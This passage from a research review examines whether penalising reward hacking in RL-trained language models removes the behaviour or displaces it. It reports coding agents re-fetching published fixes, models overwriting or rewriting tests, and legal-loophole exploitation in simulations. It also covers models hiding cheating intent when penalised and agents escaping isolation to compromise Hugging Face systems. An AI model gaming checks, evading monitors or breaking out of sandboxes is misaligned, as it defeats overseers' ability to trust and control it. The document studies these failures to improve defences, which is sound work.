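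Other reporting habits also hide what happened after a repair. Lehman and colleagues note that scientific papers usually present the final, successful experiments as if they were the only ones. Catalogues can also shorten a story so much that they no longer show what followed a repair. In *Specification Gaming Examples*, the entry on carbon atoms ends with the first exploit, and the entry on Krcah's creatures describes only the somersaulting poles, without mentioning the towers or the change of score. Even the repairs that seemed to succeed are uncertain, because researchers may have stopped looking once the behaviour seemed right and so missed any concealed misbehaviour.

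Krakovna's long list shows that designers often overlook loopholes. Some people also use it to answer the suggestion that designers can simply close each loophole, but most of its entries come from unrelated systems. An exploit found in one system doesn't show that closing that exploit would have led to a new one. Only an account that follows one system through a repair can show that.

Dharna and colleagues conclude that retraining models whenever someone finds an exploit can't reliably prevent new ones. They cite Ofria's organisms, where two measures failed before a third worked. This case supports their conclusion, but only by showing that repairs can fail. They also cite a language model that steered every story towards a wedding party, and another that remarked that it seemed to be taking a test. Neither of these two examples includes a repair, so neither shows what happens after one.

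The clearest cases of new exploits following a repair also come from systems that work differently from a language model being trained. Ofria, Krcah and Punch used evolution, which tries random changes to whole programs or designs and keeps the survivors. Deleting a mutant removes that variant, whereas a penalty in reinforcement learning makes similar behaviour less likely. With Eurisko, Lenat wrote that a heuristic "caused us to consider" using warships as fuel carriers, so people took part in the search. They could read the new rules before the next tournament, much like the chemists who altered banned drugs.

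Some evidence suggests that evolutionary algorithms and reinforcement learning find similar exploits. When researchers asked for a gait in which a six-legged robot's feet never touched the ground, an evolutionary algorithm produced one in which the robot walked upside down on its elbows. Years later, a reinforcement-learning method produced a simulated humanoid that slid along on its hips with its feet in the air. The two methods may therefore also respond to repairs in similar ways, but the only clear reinforcement-learning case in the two papers where new exploits followed a repair is hide-and-seek, and those exploits might have appeared without it.

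## Language models whose exploits were closed one after another

The older catalogues contain one clear reinforcement-learning case in which new exploits followed a repair, and the repair may not have caused them. Three projects from 2026 offer more direct evidence. In each, researchers trained language models with reinforcement learning and kept closing exploits as the models found them. In two of the projects, the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba trained coding agents. The third used simulated laws and regulations.

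### Coding agents that looked up the answer

*Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team trained a model to fix bugs in real software projects. Many of the tasks came from pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code on GitHub. For each of these, the team restored the project to its state before the fix, asked the model to repair the bug, and ran tests on the result.

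Every such task has a published answer. Programmers record a project's history with git, and a copy of the project can include later versions in which the bug is already fixed. An agent could read the fix there and submit it as its own. Others had already reported this leak, so the team used the standard protection of deleting the copy's link to GitHub and the branches and tags that lead to other versions.

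Later in training, the agents found many new ways to get the fix. They reconnected the copy to GitHub, downloaded the project again, or fetched its history with general-purpose download tools. Agents also need the network to install packages and read documentation, so the team left it on and blocked every command that contained both a link to a repository (a project's online copy) and a word such as "git" or "curl" that suggests network access. The agent then received a message that the action was prohibited. After inspecting rollouts by hand, the team reported that the broader block had "effectively eliminated" reward hacking.

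This is a plausible case of substitution. An agent that can read the fix in its own copy has little reason to download it, so the first repair probably made downloading more attractive. However, the team describes no comparison run without that repair and links the new behaviour to the model's growing capability. Both explanations may be right, since an agent needs a reason to look elsewhere and the ability to do so. Anyone who had checked only early training would have concluded that the first repair was enough, as in the worked example where hard-coding started out rare.

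The replacements also resembled the original exploit, as we would expect from Yudkowsky's argument when strategies earn their reward by the same route. They all ended with the agent copying the published fix. The broader block seems to have worked because it covered a step the new methods shared, fetching the project over the network. It would still miss a copy of the fix on a site whose address doesn't look like a repository link.

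The team concluded that nothing got through from its own reading of the rollouts, and it doesn't say how many rollouts it read or how many hacks it found. Still, this check doesn't depend on the blocking rule, because a person reading a rollout can recognise an exploit that the rule doesn't cover. The team also reports that the agent's average number of turns per task rose from 50 to 130 during training with the broader block. That fits with honest work, because copying a fix takes few steps, but an agent could also spend many turns looking for another leak.

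### A list of forbidden patterns that grew during training

In *The Verification Horizon* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the Qwen team used a penalty instead. It trained another model, Qwen-Turbo, on similar tasks. It had already removed future versions of the code and turned off the network for tasks that didn't need it. An automated review of the agents' rollouts then looked for seven kinds of suspicious behaviour:

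| Behaviour | Share of rollouts | Share of these that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving the known fix | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Looking up information about the fix online | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Searching the project's history for the fix | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Planning around how the grader works | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Tailoring the program to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Changing tests or expected outputs | 3.7% | 47.3% |
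| Changing the testing setup | 8.3% | 41.5% |

Across all rollouts, 60.0% passed. The team concludes that its earlier repairs had reduced the advantage of several known exploits, but that looking up the answer still helped.

The table supports the second half of that conclusion better than the first. Agents may tailor a program to the tests or change the testing setup mainly on problems they can't solve. Rollouts with these exploits would then pass less often than average even if the exploits helped, and training could still reinforce them on hard problems.

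The team next added a monitor that examines a record of each rollout, including its commands, network access, opened and edited files, and final code. The monitor compares this record with a list of patterns, such as searching for the original pull request or opening a page that shows the merged fix. If a rollout matches a high-risk pattern, the training program applies a token-level penalty.

The team updated the list during training to shorten the time a new exploit went unpenalised. After each interval, the team sampled rollouts from the current policy, giving priority to those that passed the tests or triggered the monitor. A language-model agent reviewed these rollouts for new exploits, and the team added recurring ones to the list.

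The team compared this training with an unmonitored run on three versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs. A solution that passes the tests is a flagged success if it triggers the monitor and a clean success if it doesn't. In the table, the arrows go from the unmonitored model to the monitored one, and the last column is the total of both kinds of success.

| Benchmark | Flagged successes | Clean successes | All successes |
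|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 41.35% → 0.70% | 36.49% → 64.98% | 77.84% → 65.68% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 23.76% → 0.84% | 50.73% → 66.33% | 74.49% → 67.17% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 20.61% → 0.13% | 33.43% → 50.27% | 54.04% → 50.40% |
| Average | 28.57% → 0.56% | 40.22% → 60.53% | 68.79% → 61.09% |

On average, flagged successes almost disappeared and clean successes rose by 20 percentage points. But the monitor defines both measures. If the agent had learned to copy the fix from a site that the monitor's patterns don't cover, those successes would count as clean. The same monitor supplied the penalty, so training rewarded the agent for any success that the monitor didn't flag. Telling honest work from an unlisted exploit would require an independent measure of success.

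The last column gives some indirect evidence. If the agent had replaced each flagged exploit with an equally effective unlisted one, its overall pass rate should have stayed near 69%. Instead it fell to 61%, with a drop on all three benchmarks, as one would expect if the agent had lost access to some of the answers.

The pass rate among unflagged rollouts supports the same conclusion. The monitor flagged 37.8% of the unmonitored model's rollouts, and about 65% of the rest passed. It flagged 1.3% of the monitored model's rollouts, and about 61% of the rest passed. So clean successes became more common because the monitor flagged far fewer rollouts, not because unflagged rollouts passed more often. This makes a powerful new exploit less likely, but the figures would be the same if the model had found an exploit that succeeds about as often as honest work.

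The monitor can also wrongly flag honest work. Programmers often search a project's history for good reasons, so an agent that did this and then worked out its own fix might still trigger the monitor. Some of the unmonitored model's flagged successes may therefore have been honest, in which case honest work improved by less than 20 points.

The comparison doesn't show how much updating the list contributed. Measuring that would take a third run that penalised only the original patterns. If successes flagged by the updated list had stayed common in that run, the updates would have been catching replacements. Penalising the original patterns would have been enough if those successes had become as rare as they did with the updates.

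Without any penalty, the unmonitored model's overall pass rate could keep rising while a growing share of its successes triggered the monitor, and late in training its clean successes fell sharply. The monitored model avoided this drop. Developers who followed only the pass rate would have preferred the unmonitored model.

*The Verification Horizon* also describes changing the reward itself when training models to build web pages. When a language-model judge scored pages from source code and screenshots, the models wrote longer and longer code to get higher scores. When the team trained with a judge that received a record of a program clicking, scrolling and typing on the page, code length stayed stable and test scores were higher. The team didn't need to penalise length, because extra code no longer brought the same advantage.

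*The Verification Horizon* concludes from work of this kind that no fixed reward can stay effective as models improve. The reward did become less useful during the unmonitored training run, but results from a few models can't establish a claim about every possible reward.

### Simulated laws with a growing list of patches

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* moves from code to laws and regulations. It introduces SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated rule systems. The researchers based 32 of them on real rules with known loopholes, such as those for US drug patents and airline tickets, and removed the amendments that had closed the loopholes. Another 20 are invented systems with planted loopholes, and the last 20 are versions of these invented systems set in fictional worlds.

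In each simulation, the model being trained reads the rules, its role and a list of outcomes that earn or lose points. A social media simulation, for example, gives 1 point for every 1,000 views and takes away 100 if the platform suspends the account. The model then writes a plan in ordinary language. A second language model, Gemini 3 Flash, identifies the actions in the plan, works out their consequences from a fixed description of the simulated world, and adds up the points. The model being trained is not given that description or the list of possible actions.

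Whenever a plan succeeds through a loophole, a language model writes a rule against it. The rule goes on a list of patches, which the model in training reads before its next attempt. The main experiments used ten iterations of six plans each.

The reward depends on whether a plan obeys the patches and how many points it earns:

| Plan | Reward |
|---|---|
| Breaks a patch or is malformed | 0 |
| Valid, but doesn't beat the best score so far | 0.5 + q |
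| Valid, and beats the best score so far | 1 + q |

Here q is between 0 and 1 and depends on how the plan's points rank among the valid plans in its group. The researchers calculate advantages as in the simplified GRPO of Liu and colleagues.

Suppose the best score so far is 300 points and the model writes the six plans below. The figures are invented, and q is spaced evenly from 1 for the best valid plan to 0 for the worst.

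| Plan | Points | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old loophole, now against a patch | 500 | 0 | −0.75 |
| Another patched loophole | 400 | 0 | −0.75 |
| New loophole | 350 | 2.00 | +1.25 |
| Unpatched variant of an old loophole | 250 | 1.17 | +0.42 |
| Honest plan | 100 | 0.83 | +0.08 |
| Honest plan that earns no points | 0 | 0.50 | −0.25 |

A patch removes all reward from the plans it covers, but it doesn't make honest plans more rewarding than the remaining loopholes. Training then reinforces a new loophole most strongly, and the next patch closes it.

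### What the trained model found

The researchers tested whether the model would rediscover the loopholes that real amendments had closed. Recall is the share of those amendments for which at least one of the model's strategies exploited the weakness the amendment closed. Precision is the share of the model's strategies that match at least one of the amendments. Gemini 3 Flash also judged the matches.

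They compared reinforcement learning with three kinds of search that leave the model unchanged, each with the same budget of 60 plans. One writes all the plans at once, without any patches. Another prompts the model repeatedly with the growing list of patches. The third is an evolutionary search that combines and alters high-scoring plans. The results for the 32 historical systems were:

| Method | Recall | Precision |
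|---|---|---|
| All plans at once | 53.75% | 84.34% |
| Repeated prompting with patches | 42.81% | 79.32% |
| Evolutionary search | 53.44% | 78.73% |
| Reinforcement learning with patches | 61.25% | 90.85% |

Once patches were in place, repeated prompting with the same growing list but no training found 18 percentage points fewer of the historical loopholes than training did. The researchers attribute this to the updates, which keep moving the model towards strategies it wouldn't otherwise have written. Their other tests partly support the finding. Four other language models trained in the same way recovered between 46% and 52% of the amendments.

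However, the unchanged model found most of these loopholes without training or patches. When it wrote all its plans at once, its recall was only 7.5 points below the trained model's. This resembles the earlier finding that training mostly reinforces strategies a model already has some tendency to try.

Training also had no advantage outside the historical systems. On the invented systems, recall was 52.0% with reinforcement learning and 52.4% with evolutionary search. In the fictional worlds, it was 52.1% with reinforcement learning and 60.6% with all the plans written at once. The researchers explain that the loopholes in these systems are planted and concentrated, so there is less to find after the first discovery.

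Another possibility is that the model's earlier training data described the real loopholes, and that training in the experiment helped it recall them. One result suggests it learned something more general. When the researchers trained it on the historical systems and tested it on the other systems, its best version scored more than 15 points higher than a model trained directly on the other systems. More than one of these explanations could be true, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

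### Making the losses twenty times larger

The researchers also multiplied every loss in the scoring rules by 0, 0.1, 0.5, 1, 5 or 20 and left the gains unchanged. At the highest setting, the loss for a suspended social media account was 2,000 points instead of 100. Larger losses delayed the first successful loophole, but recall barely changed across the range.

This is consistent with the fact that a larger penalty has no effect on a strategy that never incurs it. The losses apply to outcomes such as a suspension, which a good loophole avoids by staying within the written rules. Still, two features of the experiment make it a weak test of larger penalties in general.

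One is that the reward depends only on the order of the scores, not on the distances between them. Suppose one plan gains 400 points and loses nothing, while another gains 500 and loses 150, for totals of 400 and 350. Multiplying the loss by 20 lowers the second total to −2,500, but that plan was already in second place, so its reward may not change at all. If training used the points directly, the larger loss would push the model away from that plan much harder.

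Recall also counts a loophole once, whether the model uses it in 30 plans or in one, so a penalty could make exploits much rarer without changing recall. The result therefore shows that the model still found loopholes at some point despite larger losses, but not that it used them equally often.

A similar caution applies to the other defences the researchers tried on three of the historical systems. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how varied the model's plans are, reduced average recall from 0.70 to 0.57. Penalising the model for moving away from its starting policy made little difference, and recall stayed between 0.67 and 0.73 for penalty weights (β) from 0.001 to 0.5. The penalty may have had little to prevent, because the starting model already proposes many loopholes.

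### A hundred rounds of patching

To see what happens when patching continues, *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* extended training from 10 to 100 iterations in five of the historical systems:

| Rule system | Loopholes found | Patches at the end | Iteration with the best score | Historical amendments matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government purchasing | 46 | 42 | 50 | 80% |
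| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 70% |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 30% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 70% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 80% |

The patches did reduce the gains from exploitation. Three systems reached their best score by iteration 12, and no system reached its best score after iteration 50. In the last iteration, no plans passed in any system except airline tickets, where one in six did. The number of loopholes varied widely between systems, and not every system had an apparently endless supply. The salary cap produced only 12 in a hundred iterations.

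Many patches addressed only the visible way a plan earned points. As a result, the later, low-scoring plans often kept an old mechanism while complying with the wording of the patches, for example in the drug patent and credit card systems.

In the drug patent run, each patch targeted a different way of delaying competition. The first stopped a company from using repeated 30-month legal delays to hold up a cheaper copy of its drug. Later patches limited payments to competitors that agree to wait, and then restricted extra protection for slightly altered versions of the drug. Banning one method left the company with the same incentive to find another.

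The researchers note that this order roughly follows American legal history. Congress limited the 30-month delays in 2003, the Supreme Court opened payments for delay to antitrust scrutiny in 2013, and the remaining restrictions were still proposals in 2026. They describe the match only as a tendency. It is hard to interpret because the model that wrote the strategies and the model that wrote the patches may both have learned this history from their training text.

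The strategies that reinforcement learning produced were harder to eliminate than those from evolutionary search. The researchers pooled strategies from all the methods and, in each of five rounds, closed the most common remaining loophole. Individually, strategies from either method needed about the same number of patches, but more of the reinforcement learning strategies survived the shared rounds. The model's own judgement would also be a poor way to detect these loopholes. When the researchers asked it to review the ones it had found, it flagged only 37% as exploitative.

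### How far the simulations generalise

The scoring rules do not reward serving the purpose of the regulations. In the airline simulation, the traveller earns 1 point for each dollar saved and 50 for arriving, but nothing for paying the fare the airline intended, so a loophole that saves more money scores higher. SocioHack can therefore show what a model finds when its reward does not include the designers' purpose at all. A reward that partly measured that purpose might lead to different behaviour.

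Honest work may also have earned unusually little. The researchers asked people to check how the simulator had interpreted 64 plans. For 18, the simulator recorded no action because the plans described legitimate behaviour that wasn't on its list of actions. Such plans have few ways to earn points. This doesn't prove that honest plans always scored badly, but if they usually did, the comparison of rewards would predict continued exploitation.

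The bonus for a new best score also favours loopholes. Once a model has found a good honest plan, repeating it no longer earns the bonus, but a loophole that scores higher does. Most training doesn't require an agent to keep beating its own record. For example, a coding agent that solves a new problem honestly earns the same reward as it did for the last one.

The use of a language model as both simulator and judge raises a different worry, that the model in training might have learned to exploit Gemini's mistakes instead of the rules. The researchers tested several parts of the system:

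- Human reviewers accepted the simulator's reading of a plan in 89.8% of their judgements.
- The judge that matched strategies to amendments agreed with the final human label in 93 of 100 cases. The two human annotators had agreed with each other in 83.
- They asked the model in training which of two plans the simulator would score higher. It was right 53.7% of the time, little better than chance, and tended to choose whichever plan came first.

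The human checks make gross errors unlikely. The last test is weaker evidence, because training can shape a policy to suit a grader without making the model able to predict the grader's decisions.

The matching method can also give too much credit to broad plans. One airline plan combined so many tricks, including tickets whose last flight the traveller never takes, that it matched nine of the ten amendments by itself. High recall in that system could therefore come from a single plan that listed most of the loopholes, rather than from the model finding a new one in response to each patch.

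A stronger test of displacement would be to train the same model with and without patches and count how many of its plans used any loophole. Every reinforcement-learning run in SocioHack used patches, and the one search without patches involved no training. The results therefore show that other loopholes replaced the patched ones during training, but not whether patching raised or lowered the overall share of plans that used a loophole. The researchers present their results as evidence of a mechanism, not as a measure of real-world damage.

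*The Verification Horizon* did compare training with and without its penalty, but it measured success with the same detector that supplied the penalty. So none of the three projects shows how often displacement cancels out the benefit of a patch. But in both Qwen3-Coder-Next and SocioHack, language models moved to related strategies after researchers blocked the known ones, which makes it hard to argue that displacement happens only in evolutionary search or toy environments.

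The contrast between those two projects also suggests when a penalty is likely to displace misbehaviour. The drug patent and credit card patches followed the wording of particular strategies, and variants kept appearing. The coding agents' shortcuts shared a step that one broader rule could block, and their tasks still rewarded honest repairs. A narrow patch is therefore more worrying when an agent has many ways to reach the same reward and seldom earns it honestly. Developers have a better chance of blocking all those ways together if they can find a step that they share.

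A sequence of this kind also occurred outside planned studies of patching in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped their isolation during security evaluations and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, both describe the incident. Rogero, citing an OpenAI talk, reports that earlier that month OpenAI had revoked access that its agents had gained to an internal system and patched the flaws involved, but that the agents found another route within days.

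## When a penalty removes the behaviour, and how to tell

In the Qwen team's experiment, flagged successes almost vanished, but the monitor that flagged them also supplied the penalty. Whatever the penalty, a detector may report less misbehaviour either because the misbehaviour has stopped or because it has moved to forms the detector misses. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026), a set of command-line tasks with planted exploits, acknowledges this limit. Every hack it flags is genuine, but it detects only the exploits its designers planted, so the hacking rates it reports are lower bounds.

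A detector's record before training doesn't settle the matter either. Jiang and colleagues point out that once a detector supplies part of the reward, training changes the behaviour that the detector has to recognise. A claim of removal therefore needs a measure of the true objective that the penalty does not use. The coding company could use hidden tests, which neither the agent nor the detector sees. These invented figures, per 100 rollouts, show what such tests add:

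| Result of training | Detector reports | Programs that pass the visible tests | Programs that pass the hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 60 | 90 | 30 |
| Removal, with honest work instead | 0 | 75 | 75 |
| Substitution or concealment | 0 | 90 | 30 |
| Exploit dropped, nothing learnt | 0 | 30 | 30 |

The gap between results on the visible and hidden tests reveals displacement, and the number of programs that pass the hidden tests shows whether the agent has learnt to do the work or just fails more often. The gap can overstate cheating because, as Khalifa and colleagues note, a program with an ordinary bug can also pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones, so someone still has to read a sample of the programs.

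*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluating language models, adds that a defensible report on reward hacking should state how many independent runs it covers, what rule it uses to identify exploits, and whether the behaviour persists once the loophole is closed.

### A puzzle with an exact answer

Countdown-Code uses arithmetic puzzles for which researchers can compute the true reward exactly. The model can cheat by rewriting the test file or by changing the puzzle in the solution file. For example, one model was asked to make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10. It changed the target to 175, which equals 96 + 83 + 6 − 10.

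Only two of the eight models that Khalifa and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning alone learned to cheat. The researchers then tried training models on a stronger model's solutions first, a common step before reinforcement learning. They collected solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test file. In about 1.2% of these, or fewer than 200, o4-mini had cheated because it couldn't find an answer.

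That was enough to seed the exploit in several models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B still almost never cheated when reinforcement learning began, but their exploit rates later peaked at 80–90%. Llama 3.1 8B saw the same examples but never adopted the exploit. In another experiment, with three smaller models, the researchers fixed the number of examples at 2,000 and varied the share that were cheats. The models started hacking later at 5% than at 10% or 20%.

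They then tested remedies on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the most susceptible model. The penalised reward was:

| Rollout | Reward |
|---|---|
| Passes the test file with a correct answer | 1 |
| Passes the test file through an exploit | 1 − p |
| Fails the test file | 0 |

The penalty p was 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75. The researchers compared it with two warnings in the prompt, inoculation prompting (which tells the model during training that the exploit is allowed), and removing the bad examples before training.

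| Remedy | Exploits | Puzzles solved honestly |
|---|---|---|
| Strict warning | Below 20% | Fell to zero |
| Milder warning | Below 20% | About 40% |
| Inoculation prompting | Below 20% | Fell early, then partly recovered |
| Penalty | Below 20% | Recovered and kept improving |
| Bad examples removed | Near zero | About 78%, the highest of all |

The true reward shows that the model with the strict warning had stopped both cheating and solving puzzles. Someone who tracked only the exploits would have missed this and ranked the strict warning alongside the penalty, or even above it, because the warnings suppressed cheating faster. Removing the bad examples worked best, and it requires an exact check of the answers only once, on a fixed collection.

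### Why this penalty left nowhere to go

The penalty in Countdown-Code applies to every rollout that passes the test file without solving the puzzle. It therefore covers both tricks and any others the model might invent, so the model gains nothing by switching from one trick to another.

The formula uses the true reward to decide when this broad penalty applies, so the measure of success is not independent of the penalty. The overlap matters less than in the Qwen experiment, because the model can't earn a true reward of 1 without solving the puzzle. But it makes the result less surprising. With p = 1, the formula becomes the true reward, and designers who can compute the true reward have little need for a penalty.

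Khalifa and colleagues answer that a simpler detector would work as well. Every exploit in this task requires a change to the test file or to the numbers in the solution file, so a program could catch them all by comparing the files before and after, without checking whether the answer was right.

Nobody tested the narrower penalty that designers might write after seeing only one exploit. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen o4-mini's cheats, almost always rewrote the test file. The smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, always changed the target. A penalty for editing the test file would not have covered changing the target, which a closely related model had learned to do on its own.

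Honest success was also within the model's reach, and the formula makes this important. Even at p = 0.75 an exploit earns 0.25, which is more than a failure earns. Under GRPO, training reinforces a rollout that scores above its group's average. If a share h of the group solves the puzzle honestly and a share x cheats, the average is h + x(1 − p). The exploit scores below this average only when

h / (1 − x) > 1 − p

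The left-hand side is the success rate among rollouts that don't cheat. So the smallest penalty discourages exploits only on puzzles that honest attempts solve more than 75% of the time. The threshold is 50% for the middle penalty and 25% for the largest. This fits the researchers' finding that larger penalties worked better. On a puzzle the model can never solve, an exploit has a positive advantage at all three settings. For example, if two of eight rollouts cheat and the rest fail, the average reward at the largest penalty (p = 0.75) is about 0.06, and each exploit scores about 0.19 above it. The researchers don't report which exploits remained after the penalty, but the hardest puzzles would be a sensible place to look.

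Testing the models on other tasks gives a more independent measure. The researchers gave the trained models programming problems from two collections, HumanEval and LeetCodeDataset, with up to three tests visible and the rest hidden. A separate language model judged whether the programs that passed the visible tests had done so by cheating, for instance by copying the expected values. Cheating became less common among these programs as the penalty in the puzzle training increased, falling from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on LeetCodeDataset.

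Hard-coding of this kind differs from rewriting a test file, so a penalty on one form of cheating was followed by less of another. That is the opposite of substitution, and it resembles the diffusion of benefits that criminologists have found. The result shows that the penalty weakened a general tendency to cheat, but not what the model would have done if hard-coding had been rewarded, because the puzzle training never rewarded it. The tendency hadn't disappeared either, since the rate on HumanEval was still above the 3% measured before any of this training. The judge's labels had moderate to substantial agreement with those of human annotators.

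### The same penalty with different random seeds

A penalty can work in one training run and fail in the next, even when only the random seed differs. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* studies this with Qwen3-4B, a small language model, and a loophole that lets the model overwrite run_tests with its own version. A program again earns 0.5 for compiling and 3 more for passing. After training, the researchers measure the true objective by closing the loophole and running the real tests.

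The team published their first experiments in December 2025, with three runs for each method. Without any remedy, the model learned the exploit in every run, usually within 80 to 100 training steps, and then used it on about 79% of evaluation problems. The researchers subtracted 3 points whenever a detector fired. They compared several detectors, including an exact check for the exploit, the same check with some of its answers flipped at random, and a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations.

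| Detector behind the penalty | Accuracy during training | Exploits after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact check | 100% | About 0% |
| Exact check with flipped answers | 90% | 15% on average, with one failed run |
| Probe | About 80% | 0% |

With the exact check, the models solved more problems than models trained without the loophole, which surprised the researchers. Penalties from a language-model judge that was right only about half the time during training also gave some protection, but reduced coding ability.

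The researchers also tried screening, which drops flagged rollouts from training instead of penalising them. Four screening runs ended with exploits in more than 20% of cases, compared with one penalty run. The researchers suggest that penalising an exploit also discourages related behaviour, such as failed attempts at the same exploit, while dropping it does not.

The one failed penalty run used the detector with 90% accuracy. When that detector catches nine exploits in ten, an exploit earns on average

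0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

An honest program that compiles but fails earns 0.5. Most honest programs failed, so the exploit still earned more on average than honest work usually did. A penalty of 4 would have lowered the exploit's average reward to −0.1, but it would also have taken more reward from any honest program the detector wrongly flagged.

The later round used ten seeds for each method and doubled training to 400 steps. Most runs with a penalty from a probe or a judge now learned the exploit. As training went on, the models adapted in ways that made both kinds of detector less accurate.

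The two rounds contradict each other less than this suggests, because the detectors had also changed. The December 2025 probe had learned from examples of this exploit. The standard probe in the later round had learned from general examples of deception, and in a test before training it caught only 51% of the exploits. When the researchers instead used examples from earlier runs in which the model had hacked, the probe suppressed the exploit both in the seeds that supplied the examples and in new ones. They ran that comparison on somewhat easier problems, which may also have helped.

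A detector's accuracy before training was also a poor guide to how well it would work during training. Several language-model judges were about equally accurate beforehand, but the more capable ones held up better once training began. Models trained with a penalty from GLM 5.1, the strongest performer, solved 19.4% of test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained with a penalty from Qwen3 235B. A model can learn to exploit a detector's mistakes only if they are consistent, and artificial detectors whose mistakes were purely random matched or beat real detectors of similar accuracy.

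A heavier penalty helped only up to a point. Light penalties, and penalties from detectors that seldom fired, failed to stop the exploit. When the researchers doubled the penalty's weight and made it proportional to the probe's score, 40% of runs collapsed into producing wrong programs. They count these collapses as failures, which they would have missed by counting only overwritten tests.

Easier problems reduced hacking even without a penalty. On the standard problems, which the model solved about 20% of the time at the start, every unpenalised run learned the exploit. On the easiest set, which it solved 49% of the time at the start, only 60% of runs learned it, about 70 steps later on average. The researchers doubled the length of the runs on the easy set to see whether hacking was only delayed, and found little change.

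### When the measure rewards the exploit

The same project shows that a measure of performance can mislead. In another of its tasks, the model writes a short biography of a famous person. The reward combines the number of factual claims, the share that are true and the quality of the writing, with double weight on the number of claims. Models trained on this reward padded their biographies with invented details.

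A stronger judge, a more sensitive threshold and easier examples together reduced the exploit rate by 86 percentage points. The share of claims that the checker could confirm rose from 11% to 32%, although training with equal weights reached 49%. The penalty lowered the project's overall performance score from 1.46 to 1.25, but it clearly improved accuracy and writing quality. The overall score gives the three parts equal weight and still counts an invented claim towards the level of detail.

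A measure must be kept out of the penalty and must also give no credit for whatever the exploit produces. Hidden tests meet the second requirement when a model overwrites the visible tests, because a useless program fails the hidden tests however it passed the visible ones.

### Misbehaviour that remains in other settings

Even a good measure covers only the situations where someone applies it. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published a study of Claude models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning. As Rogero recounts, learning to cheat greatly increased other misbehaviour, including deception, interference with monitoring and sabotage of safety research.

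MacDiarmid and colleagues compared several remedies for the spread of misbehaviour. A penalty from an exact detector was effective. They also tried ordinary safety training, which uses human feedback on prompts that resemble everyday chats. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that this training reduced misbehaviour to zero in chat-like tests, but that up to 70% of the earlier misbehaviour remained in agentic tests, where a model carries out a task by taking actions. Inoculation prompting reduced misbehaviour by 75–90%.

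The safety training wasn't a penalty on a particular exploit, so its partial failure isn't strictly a case of displacement. But it does show that the test for removal can miss remaining misbehaviour, since a developer who had checked only conversations would have reported complete success.

Dubiński and colleagues investigated this pattern in experiments of their own. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on harmful examples, such as program code with hidden security flaws, and applied remedies that earlier work had recommended. They then asked the models questions unrelated to the examples, with and without a cue that recalled them. In one case the cue was a request to write the answer as a piece of Python text. The results for GPT-4o include:

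| Training | Cue | Harmful answers without the cue | Harmful answers with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% harmless recipes | A fishing trip instead of a road trip | 0% | 8.7% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% harmless chats | Answer as Python text | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code, followed by 10,000 harmless chats | Answer as Python text | Near zero | 0.41% |

The last row most closely resembles a developer correcting a model after the fact, and it shows by far the smallest effect. Corrective training on that scale removed nearly all the misbehaviour, with or without the cue. The first two rows are more worrying, because mixing harmless examples with the harmful ones left a substantial problem that ordinary questions did not reveal.

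Inoculation prompting left traces of the same kind. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained on wrong answers to trivia questions that it had itself written, under an instruction that asked for wrong answers. It later gave no harmful answers to other questions under two similar-looking instructions, one of which asked for right answers, but it gave them 11.6% of the time under the original instruction. That rate was 21.6% when a different model had written the wrong answers.

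These experiments show that misbehaviour can become conditional in this way when training teaches good and bad behaviour in recognisably different contexts. None of them used a penalty or reinforcement learning, so they don't show that penalties have this effect. A coding agent that loses points only in environments with a detector is in a similar position, so the natural precaution is to test it where no detector has ever operated, and with cues from the tasks on which it used to cheat. The experiments with run_tests included a small check of this kind, in which the researchers renamed the test function after training. A model that had only learned to write or avoid one particular name would have behaved differently once the name changed.

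A model's written reasoning is not a safe substitute for such tests. Rogero, citing work by Bowen Baker and colleagues (2025), reports that penalising a model for stating an intent to cheat can lead it to hide the intent and keep cheating.

### Conditions behind the successful penalties

The rewards in the run_tests experiments make it possible to calculate how good a detector had to be. Let s be the share of problems that honest attempts solve, d the share of exploits that the detector catches, and f the share of honest programs that it wrongly flags. With a penalty of 3, honest work earns 0.5 + 3s − 3f on average and an exploit earns 3.5 − 3d. Honest work is ahead when

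s > 1 − (d − f)

Applied to the detectors in the two rounds, with their accuracy as it stood before the models adapted, this gives:

| Detector | Exploits caught | Honest programs flagged | Solve rate that honest work needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact check | 100% | 0% | Above 0% |
| Probe trained on this exploit | 92% | About 5% | 13% |
| Exact check, 10% of answers flipped | 90% | 10% | 20% |
| Probe trained on general deception | 51% | About 10% | 59% |
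| Exact check, 30% of answers flipped | 70% | 30% | 60% |

The model solved about 20% of the standard problems at first and about 35% by the time exploits usually began rising sharply. The exact check and the specialised probe were therefore good enough from the start. The detector with 90% accuracy was borderline, which may be why it succeeded in some runs and failed in another. The general probe required a solve rate that the model never approached, so its penalty would probably have failed even if the model had not adapted to it.

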